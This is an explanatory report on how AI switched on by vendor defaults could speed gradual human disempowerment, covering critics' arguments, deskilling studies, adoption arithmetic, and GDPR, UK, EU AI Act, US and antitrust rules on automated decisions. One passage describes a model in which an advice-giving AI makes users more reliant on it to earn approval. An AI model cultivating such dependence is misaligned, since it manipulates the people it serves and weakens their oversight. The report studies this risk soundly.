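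They also argue that the economy, the state and culture would make each other worse. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for looser rules and pay for messages that make AI more acceptable. Fixing one system can put more strain on another. For example, if the state shares AI profits with people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

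The argument assumes that AI will eventually outcompete people at nearly all work, including decision-making, and that those who hold back from using it will lose out to competitors. It also assumes that laws and good intentions will not protect people for long once institutions can do without them, and that institutions serve people fairly well today. An online essay, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes the last assumption. It cites a study of 1,779 American policy issues, which found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. This objection changes the argument's starting point more than its direction, because the essay argues that dependence on AI will take hold faster if institutions are already in poor shape.

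### What the critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even without wages, some people would still own capital that AI could invest for them, so power would be concentrated in a small group of humans. For presidents and chief executives to lose control as well, the essay argues, AI would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing something other than what people want from it. Leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a response. The essay guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

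Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually, since one was executed and another deposed.

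The disagreement matters less for a single institution than for humanity as a whole. A benefits claimant who can't get anyone to reconsider a decision has lost influence, whether the power has passed to software or to a minister.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI. Kulveit answers this kind of argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, saying that people tend to assume some other system will solve the problem. They assume, for example, that the state will make up for lost wages, or that culture will hold the state accountable. But all of these systems would come to need people less at the same time. Kulveit also expects future AI to answer mainly to the companies and governments that build it, and expects weaker AI to have already changed those institutions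 by then.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives less reason to rely on law. In its mathematical model, AI's gains from trading with people shrink to zero as it stops depending on them. Legal protection is then sufficient only while AI's remaining dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. This result concerns AI that seeks the resources humans have, so it has little bearing on an office assistant.

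In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as onlookers. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that slows it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently bargained and gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were. The EU, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so its spread is unlikely to be uniform.

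This is a serious gap in the original argument, although Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking's direct impact was often short-lived. Workers also need an occasion to resist. Screenwriters could strike over a contract, but when a setting changes overnight, workers have no contract to reject and often no announcement to protest against.

### A change that nobody decides on

The claim that defaults speed the gradual loss of human control over institutions depends on several steps, some much better supported than others. Below, a step is "measured" if someone has observed it with AI itself, "plausible" if related evidence supports it, and "speculative" if it rests mainly on argument.

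AI can enter an institution without the institution deciding to adopt it. GitHub and Microsoft turned on new models by default for customers whose administrators had done nothing. It is plausible, but not established, that this reduces scrutiny, because an office that gets a tool in an update can skip the questions it would ask before buying one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how individually reasonable decisions to hand work to AI could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. Defaults could produce the same result with fewer decisions. But people sometimes notice defaults. Mozilla's plans for AI in Firefox caused a backlash before most users had seen the features, and Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over its subscriptions.

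### From habit to lock-in

In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the British government, describes four stages that might come next. People first experiment with AI on easy tasks, such as drafting emails. If they find it useful, the experiment becomes a habit and spreads to more important decisions without any extra oversight. Habits then shape how work is organised, which makes other tools and methods harder to adopt even when they are just as good (path dependency). Finally, the institution builds its processes and systems around the tool, and people's preference for the familiar "locks defaults in".

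Studies have measured the link from use to habit, but it is weaker than this sequence suggests. AI use rose over four weeks at Alibaba but fell in the 66-firm Copilot trial once the novelty wore off. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the share of people who considered AI normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2% over three survey rounds. The sample seems to have been very small, and AI was changing at the time.

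A mathematical model suggests another way for habits to form. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes an AI that can only give advice and earns a reward whenever the user approves. The AI's messages can make the user more likely to follow its advice. In a short relationship, the AI does best by simply answering questions, but in a long enough one it does better by first making the user more reliant. In one worked example, the best strategy includes cultivating reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Regularly erasing the AI's memory removes the incentive to cultivate reliance. If real assistants behaved like this, which is speculative, whether an assistant remembers its users by default could matter more than whether it is turned on by default.

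Institutions could plausibly rebuild their processes around AI they received by default. Suppose the benefits office gets automatic case summaries. After a few months, caseworkers stop writing their own cover notes because the summaries contain the same information. The office then drops the cover note from its form and instructs recruits, in a new training manual, to start with the summary. By then, turning off the feature would mean redesigning the form, rewriting the manual and teaching people to write notes again.

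Railways show how such an arrangement can last. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible track widths, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Jedlička uses this case to argue that lock-in often depends less on technical quality than on coordination, routine and money already spent. A vendor's default could become locked in for the same reasons, but there seems to be no study that follows offices from adopting an AI default to rebuilding their processes around it.

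### Whether people lose the skill

An institution becomes dependent on AI largely when its people lose their skills. The most discussed study of this loss is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 Polish doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures but 22.4% of the later ones. One interpretation is that they had got used to the AI pointing things out.

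The study was not randomised, however, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several problems that other researchers raised. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

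A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the inexperienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill by the end.

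The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The uncertainty range for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 procedures in the last phase. The studies also measured different outcomes, since not every polyp is an adenoma. Together, they do not settle whether months of working with AI make doctors worse when they work without it.

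Experiments outside medicine show clearer losses, but over minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems. But the rules for excluding participants may have left more weak solvers in the AI group. A second experiment corrected this. Among the 585 people in its final sample, those who had used the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

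How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a school experiment with a similar result, in which unrestricted AI harmed pupils' later performance in mathematics and a version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. It also warns that none of these experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill.

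In the experiment closest to a test of defaults, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles and charged some of them more than others for each hint from a simulated AI. People who paid the lower price asked for help 6.67 times on average, and those who paid the higher price asked 3.33 times. Everyone then worked without AI.

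| Access to AI during practice | Gain in speed, in correct placements per minute | Time per puzzle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| At the higher price | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| At the lower price | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The pattern is consistent with easy access weakening practice. But the differences in requests and in overall gains passed only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. The difference in time per puzzle was more robust. In a further analysis, Wu and colleagues found that the time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted their improvement, but the number of requests did not.

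Studies have measured a short-term loss of performance, but a lasting loss of professional skill is plausible and contested. An institution can also lose a skill without any individual becoming worse at it. At the law firm that stopped training its juniors, for example, the senior lawyers might stay as good as ever until they retired. Neither colonoscopy study could detect this kind of loss, because both followed doctors who had already learned to work without AI.

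### When the old way of working disappears

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes a process in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a slow and costly obstacle and hand more of it to AI. People lose the ability to do the work, then the ability to challenge how the AI does it, and eventually the change becomes irreversible. This account of the distant future is speculative, and Sahoo presents it as a causal argument, not a finding.

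The start of this process is easier to imagine. The benefits office might stop accepting paper forms, give up the desks its caseworkers used and store its records in a format that only the AI system reads well. Vendors can also remove older methods, as Microsoft plans to do with login codes sent by text message.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, the institutions that received AI through software updates are probably still far from permanent dependence. Microsoft's removal of Copilot from university accounts was an unplanned test of that dependence, and it affected few people at UW–Madison.

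### One vendor's setting, thousands of institutions

A default can move thousands of offices to the same AI product on the same day, whereas without one they adopt AI at different times and from different suppliers. Measurements of GitHub's rollout in August and September showed this effect on the availability of AI. The consequences for how institutions work are plausible but have not been measured.

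Suppose 1,000 offices use ten AI suppliers in equal numbers, and each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, faults will affect ten offices a year. If all 1,000 offices keep the same supplier's default, the average is still ten, but in most years no office is affected, and about once a century every office is affected at once. When that happens, there is no unaffected office to take over urgent cases or to notice that its results differ from the others'.

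The same applies to errors that nobody recognises as faults. If one office wrongly refuses an applicant, they can often try another, but this won't help if both use the same model and settings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) raises a related concern about values. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could win even if their work doesn't reflect human values, provided it is cheaper or better in other respects. A shared default could spread the same bias to all such teams, although this is speculative.

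Concentration also makes a default easier to reverse, because one vendor can switch the feature off everywhere and a regulator has to persuade only that company.

### Would competition bring AI in anyway?

Defaults may matter little if AI is going to spread regardless. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives institutions to adopt AI, so a default might bring forward a result that was coming anyway. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 75% of knowledge workers were already using generative AI, and notes that much of this use was unauthorised. This partly supports the objection, since those workers did not need a default to start using AI.

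A simple calculation shows when the objection works. Suppose that every year a constant share r of the offices still without AI decide to turn it on. The share of all offices that have it after t years is

coverage = 1 − (1 − r)^t

Under an opt-out default, suppose instead that 5% of offices refuse and the rest have AI immediately.

| How AI arrives | Offices with AI after five years | Time until 95% have it |
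|---|---|---|
| 10% of remaining offices opt in each year | 41% | About 28 years |
| 30% opt in each year | 83% | About 8 years |
| 60% opt in each year | 99% | About 3 years |
| Opt-out default that 5% refuse | 95% | None |

The default reaches the same coverage about three years sooner than opt-in if demand is strong, and nearly three decades sooner if demand is weak. With strong demand, opt-in slightly overtakes the default by the fifth year. Defaults therefore matter most for features that few institutions would have sought out.

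Real adoption is rarely this steady, and competition tends to speed it up because each office that adopts AI puts pressure on the others. If the yearly share starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points each year, coverage passes 95% in the seventh year. The objection is then much stronger than the first row suggests, though seven years is still a long time given how quickly AI changes.

Demand varies widely between products. When Microsoft made multi-factor login free, the share of organisations' users who had it rose by only about one percentage point in a year. AI chatbots have spread faster, and many Danish workers had used ChatGPT at work within about a year of its launch. Demand for an extra AI supplier, a connector to internal records or a setting that lets an agent act without approval may be closer to that for multi-factor login, since few employees are likely to request these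 things.

Competition is also weaker in some institutions than in others. A software company that ignores a useful tool may lose customers, but a claimant can't take a disability claim to a rival benefits office, and a slow court doesn't go out of business. Governments feel other pressures, such as tight budgets and rivalry with other states, but these act less directly on a single office. A default could make more difference in these institutions than in a competitive market.

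### Coverage is not dependence

The table counts offices where AI is switched on, but many of them may hardly use it. Offices that have it only because of a default are likely to use it least, since they did not want it enough to turn it on themselves.

Among 1,000 offices with weak demand, about 410 would have AI after five years of opt-in. Suppose 30% of these, or 123, have rebuilt an important process around it. Under the default, 950 offices would have AI, including the 410 that would have opted in. If only 10% of the other 540 rebuild a process, the total rises by 54 to 177. The default more than doubles the number of offices with AI but increases the number moving toward dependence by 44%. The 30% and 10% rates are invented, and even offices that have rebuilt a process may still have staff who could do the work by hand.

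This reasoning doesn't apply to features that nobody has to open. If recommendations appear in every file, or an agent sends letters unless someone stops it, reluctant offices will use AI nearly as much as keen ones. The bail recommendations in Kentucky changed decisions even though judges overruled most of them. Defaults are therefore most likely to increase dependence when they put AI into the work itself, in places where few people would have asked for it.

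### When timing alone could change the outcome

Even if every office would eventually adopt AI, a delay could matter when something else has to happen first. Legislation is the clearest example. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before AI replaces their citizens as the main source of revenue, because afterwards they will have less incentive to look after those citizens. Suppose a legislature needs five years to pass and enforce a safeguard. With weak demand, 41% of offices would have adopted AI by then if they had to opt in, compared with 95% if it were on by default. Many more institutions would have reason to resist the safeguard in the second case.

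With a slower rollout, a good number of benefits offices also keep working without AI for longer. Meanwhile, a government can check whether they make better or worse decisions than offices that use it, and can borrow their staff if the AI fails. If only 5% of offices still work without AI, they have few staff to lend and are probably unusual, which makes the comparison less reliable. Late adopters also get a more mature product and can learn from other offices' mistakes.

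But delaying a good tool makes claimants wait longer for correct decisions. Early exposure can also teach people what AI gets wrong while they still have the skills to notice. Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies need time to develop "cultural antibodies" to new technologies. People may develop them faster by using AI than by avoiding it. The Behavioural Insights Team called the 6 to 18 months after its 2025 report "a decisive period" for shaping these norms, but did not explain how it chose that period.

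Staff turnover probably affects how long a default stays easy to reverse more than the software does. Suppose 10% of the benefits office's experienced caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements learn the job only with AI. If the office started using AI in 2026, about 81% of the staff in 2028 would still have done the work without it. That share would fall below half by 2033 and below a quarter by 2040.

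## Which defaults do laws and courts already set for AI?

Like a vendor switching on a setting, a legislature can change what happens in thousands of offices by choosing the rule that applies if nobody acts. When software refuses a benefits claim and the claimant does nothing, the law determines whether the refusal stands or a caseworker had to look at the file first.

Most of these rules concern decisions about people, and few mention software settings. They differ mainly in who has to act to get a human involved.

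### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

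Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions about individuals, protects people who never invoke it. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022) that it can be read as a prohibition or as a right that each person must claim. If people had to claim it, automation would be the default for everyone who stayed silent. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* argues for reading it as a prohibition, because companies could otherwise count on people not knowing about the right or not enforcing it. The EU's Court of Justice also read it as a prohibition in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

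The court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally decides. An office might therefore be making automated decisions in law if its caseworkers accept nearly all the recommendations that are already on the screen when they open a file. The court did not say how often staff would have to disagree to avoid this.

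Where an exception applies, the default is reversed. A bank that relies on a contract or consent can let its software decide, but it must let customers obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A customer who does nothing gets the software's decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes human intervention as something a person may have a right to obtain, which is different from a review that happens without a request. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data.

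In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The original article was still in force in September 2026, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### The British move from prohibition to permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on February 5, 2026. They do not apply to decisions made before then. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls the old approach "ban-with-exceptions" and the new one "allow-with-safeguards".

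A British organisation can now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, but it still needs a lawful reason to use the personal data. Conditions similar to the old ones still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A benefits office could therefore automate a decision on a disability claim only with the claimant's explicit consent, or if the law allowed it and there was a substantial public interest. These conditions would not usually apply to a decision on a parking permit.

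After an automated decision, the organisation must give the affected person information about the decision and a way to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The person must ask for the human review. If an office's software refuses 1,000 permits and 50 applicants ask for a review, someone has to look at those 50 cases, but the other 950 refusals can stand without anyone reading them.

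*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that a person affected by an automated decision must be able to start a review of it, so an organisation cannot meet the requirement by spot-checking its own decisions. The reviewer needs access to the facts behind the decision and the authority to change it. The organisation must normally respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

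While Parliament was considering the change, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where the decisions used sensitive data. The main change is to decisions that fit no exception under the old rules and therefore needed a human from the start. People lose less where a decision already fell under an exception, because they usually had to ask for a human under the old rules too.

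The police work under a separate version of the rules with an unusual default. They can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid harming an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. They must do this without the suspect having to ask, since the suspect may not know about the decision.

### When a human counts as involved

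All the British safeguards depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated, which the 2025 Act defines as having no meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the ICO, explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a suitably trained person should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. An algorithm that sets factory workers' pay for each shift without review makes solely automated decisions, whereas a manager who checks the records from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved.

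Organisations can misjudge whether a person is really making a decision, or find it convenient to do so. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the regulator found that many employers described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement. Applicants in those cases should have received the safeguards for automated decisions, but an employer that believes its managers make the decisions has no reason to offer them.

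The test is much easier to pass for Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision doesn't count if an official has that opportunity but never uses it.

The boundary could also move without another Act, because a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulator also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the draft guidance will inform, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

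### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR is the rule that comes closest to regulating a software setting. It requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. Personal data must not become available to an indefinite number of people unless the individual concerned does something to allow it.

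Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to write meeting minutes. The assistant may need to process what people say, but the employer probably doesn't need to keep the full recording for years or let the whole company read the transcript. Under Article 25, keeping the data only briefly and giving access only to participants would be safer defaults. The article does not require the assistant to be off by default, because an employer may be able to show that producing minutes this way is a legitimate purpose and needs the data.

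The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the employer. The employer remains responsible for the data even if its administrator never changed the vendor's setting.

The UK has kept Article 25 and added to it. According to the government's notes on the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, providers of online services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support children when designing how their services process data. This could affect an AI feature in a commercial homework app, but it adds no requirements for a caseworker's software.

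### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their intended use. Its high-risk category includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing people's eligibility for public benefits and scoring their credit, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A general writing assistant is not high-risk just because a government office uses it.

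Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, vendors must also enable overseers to stay aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

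This duty requires making awareness possible, which is less than preventing over-reliance. A vendor might try to meet it with a warning and a training module, while the case files still open with the AI's recommendation filled in. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on vendors does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiments on recommendations support that concern, since time pressure made pathologists' errors larger, and the office, rather than the vendor, sets the workload.

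Article 14 also does not usually specify what happens if the overseer does nothing, so an office can let the AI's output take effect unless someone intervenes. Its final paragraph is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so it cannot act if they do not respond. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

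The oversight duty in Article 14 was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it six days before that date. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The EU said it postponed the duty because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

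The high-risk rules also exempt systems that vendors put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that Article 14 does not cover, provided the vendor first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Vendors update online software often, so many may lose the exemption, but a minor update would not end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if nothing about them changes.

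The same amendments weakened a duty that could have helped reduce automation bias. Vendors and the organisations using their AI previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about the AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### The right to opt out of AI in American agencies

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but the White House budget office (OMB) briefly gave the public something like an opt-out from the government's own use of AI.

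OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to offer a prominent, convenient and easy-to-reach way to opt out of the AI "in favor of a human alternative", where this was practicable and lawful. AI was still the default, but people who knew about the option could ask for a human before the agency made a decision.

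The exceptions were broad. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect or investigate fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crimes. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or that the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship. An agency with too few caseworkers might have argued undue hardship, and it is also more likely to depend on the AI.

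OMB separately required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refusal of benefits, and to have a person consider any appeal where practicable. Staff operating the AI needed training on problems such as automation bias. Agencies were also supposed to introduce new or updated AI features gradually where possible, rather than to everyone at once, so that they had time to notice harm.

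The Trump administration replaced these rules on April 3, 2025, four months after the deadline for offering the opt-out. The new memo, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), dropped the opt-out and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). The memo also dropped specific requirements to assess fairness and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

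The new memo kept much of the rest. For what it calls high-impact AI, agencies must still test systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and offer timely human review and appeals. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reports that agencies had 365 days to document these practices. Their chief AI officers can waive requirements but must publish the waivers.

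The main difference for the public is that a person could ask for a human at the start under the 2024 rules, but the 2025 rules provide one only after a decision, through review or appeal. Without the duty to notify, a person may not know that AI was involved. Other laws often require an agency to explain a refusal, but the explanation doesn't have to mention AI. Both memos applied only to federal agencies, and a new administration can rewrite such a memo without Congress.

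### The Google ruling and the Gemini app

American courts have intervened more directly in who may buy a default. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, partly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. Google spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021.

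In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. For example, Google cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, or forbid them to install a rival's AI product as well. The case was about search, but Mehta included Gemini so that Google could not use the same tactics to dominate AI assistants.

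Google can still pay to be the default. Judge Mehta declined to ban the payments because losing them could seriously harm phone makers and browser companies. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year, for AI apps as well as search. The contracts now end by default unless Google and the phone maker renew them, which gives rivals a chance to bid each year.

Mehta also refused to order a choice screen. His refusal may have made little difference, since a choice screen at installation barely reduced Google's share of desktop search in Allcott and colleagues' simulation.

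Google appealed in January 2026. It asked to postpone orders to share search data and services with competitors, but not the limits on default contracts. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

These remedies protect competition between AI products but do not limit how much people use AI. If a phone maker replaces Gemini with ChatGPT when its contract ends, its customers still get an AI assistant by default. More competition could even put AI in more places, because several companies can now bid for the same default position. The ruling also leaves Google free to include Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. The European settlement over Teams did concern office software, but it too was meant to help rival products. The Australian case over Copilot was about what Microsoft had told subscribers.

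### What each rule does when nobody acts

| Rule | What happens under silence | Who can change it | Does it reach workplace software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A human must take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | The affected person, by explicit consent; lawmakers, by authorising automation; also lifted where a contract makes automation necessary | Only where it makes significant decisions about people |
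| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Most automated decisions stand | The affected person, by asking for human review | Only where it makes significant decisions about people |
| EU and UK GDPR, Article 25 | Software should process only the personal data each purpose requires | The organisation, if it can justify a purpose that needs more data | Yes, where it handles personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | The AI's output can usually take effect; a remote identification match cannot | The human overseer, by overriding or stopping the system | Only in high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
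| US memo of 2024 (replaced) | The agency could use AI to decide | The affected person, by opting out in advance | Only federal agencies' AI that affected people's rights |
| US memo of 2025 | The AI-assisted decision stands | The affected person, by seeking review or appealing | Only federal agencies' high-impact AI |
| *United States v. Google* | A default contract ends after a year | Google and its partner, by signing a new one | Barely; it covers deals for phones and browsers, not office suites |

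## Could protective defaults slow the loss of control, and would they hold?

A protective default keeps a human decision, a check or a non-AI way of working in place unless someone chooses otherwise. Few laws specify default settings for workplace software, so protective defaults mostly have to come from vendors or from the institution itself. The six main kinds would each interrupt a different step between a software update and dependence on AI.

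| Protective default | Example in a benefits office | Step it would interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Off until an administrator chooses | A new AI model stays unavailable until someone reviews it | From a vendor's update to availability |
| Active choice after a trial | After a month's trial, each team must say whether it wants to keep the assistant | From first use to unexamined habit |
| Permission that expires | An agent's permission to send letters ends after a year unless a manager renews it | From habit to lock-in |
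| Human judgement first | Caseworkers record a view before the recommendation appears | From use to over-reliance |
| Approval for consequential actions | A caseworker must approve any order to stop a payment | From an AI's output to its effect on a claimant |
| A working non-AI route | Staff decide some cases each week without AI | From reliance to dependence |

Researchers have tested two of these defaults directly with AI, and neither test was very encouraging. Doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer did about as well as doctors who saw it first, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. The evidence for the other four defaults comes mostly from pensions, banking and web search.

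One doubt applies to all six. A vendor that earns money when customers say yes has a reason to keep asking until they do.

### The overdraft rule

American regulators created a protective default of this kind for bank customers in 2010. Many banks had been covering card purchases that exceeded the customer's balance and charging a fee. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calculated that a typical $27 fee on a $20 overdraft lasting a week equalled an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. Under the new rule, banks could charge such fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases only if the customer had agreed in advance. The regulators cited the research on pension enrolment and expected people to stay with the default.

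The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, later collected figures from large banks. The table combines figures from two CFPB reports, *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) and *Overdraft and NSF Practices at Very Large Financial Institutions* (2024).

| Accounts | Share that had agreed to overdraft cover |
|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2011 | 16.1% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22.3% |
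| No overdrafts in early 2010 | 11.3% by the end of 2010 |
| More than ten overdrafts in early 2010 | 44.7% by the end of 2010 |
| The same heavy users, at the two banks with the highest rates | 65.6% |
| The same heavy users, at the two banks with the lowest rates | 16.2% |
| Eligible accounts at five large institutions, 2022 | 23.9% |

Most customers kept the default, including more than half of the heaviest overdraft users. The CFPB reported that heavy users who did not agree to overdraft coverage cut their fees by more than $450 on average in the second half of 2010.

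Willis still judges that the default failed, because regulators meant it mainly for frequent overdrafters, who were the most likely to give it up. They were also the customers banks most wanted back. CFPB's *Data Point* (2017) reports that about 8% of accounts paid almost 75% of all overdraft fees. An AI default could fail in the same way. It might last in quiet offices with little use for the product but disappear in an overloaded benefits office, where the vendor can sell the most and mistakes affect the most claimants.

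In a survey that Willis cites, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card purchase refused than pay a $35 fee, although some heavy users may have wanted overdraft cover. Differences in customers' preferences may explain part of the gap between banks, but a fourfold gap under the same rule suggests that what the banks did also mattered.

Some banks marketed overdraft cover persistently. They stationed staff at cash machines, telephoned frequent overdrafters and made people click yes or no before they could reach their online accounts. In one survey, almost half of the people who had agreed to cover said they did so partly to stop the marketing. In the same research, 60% wanted to avoid a fee for refused card purchases, although no such fee existed. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, argued that the rule had empowered customers to make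 informed choices (ABA Banking Journal, 2019).

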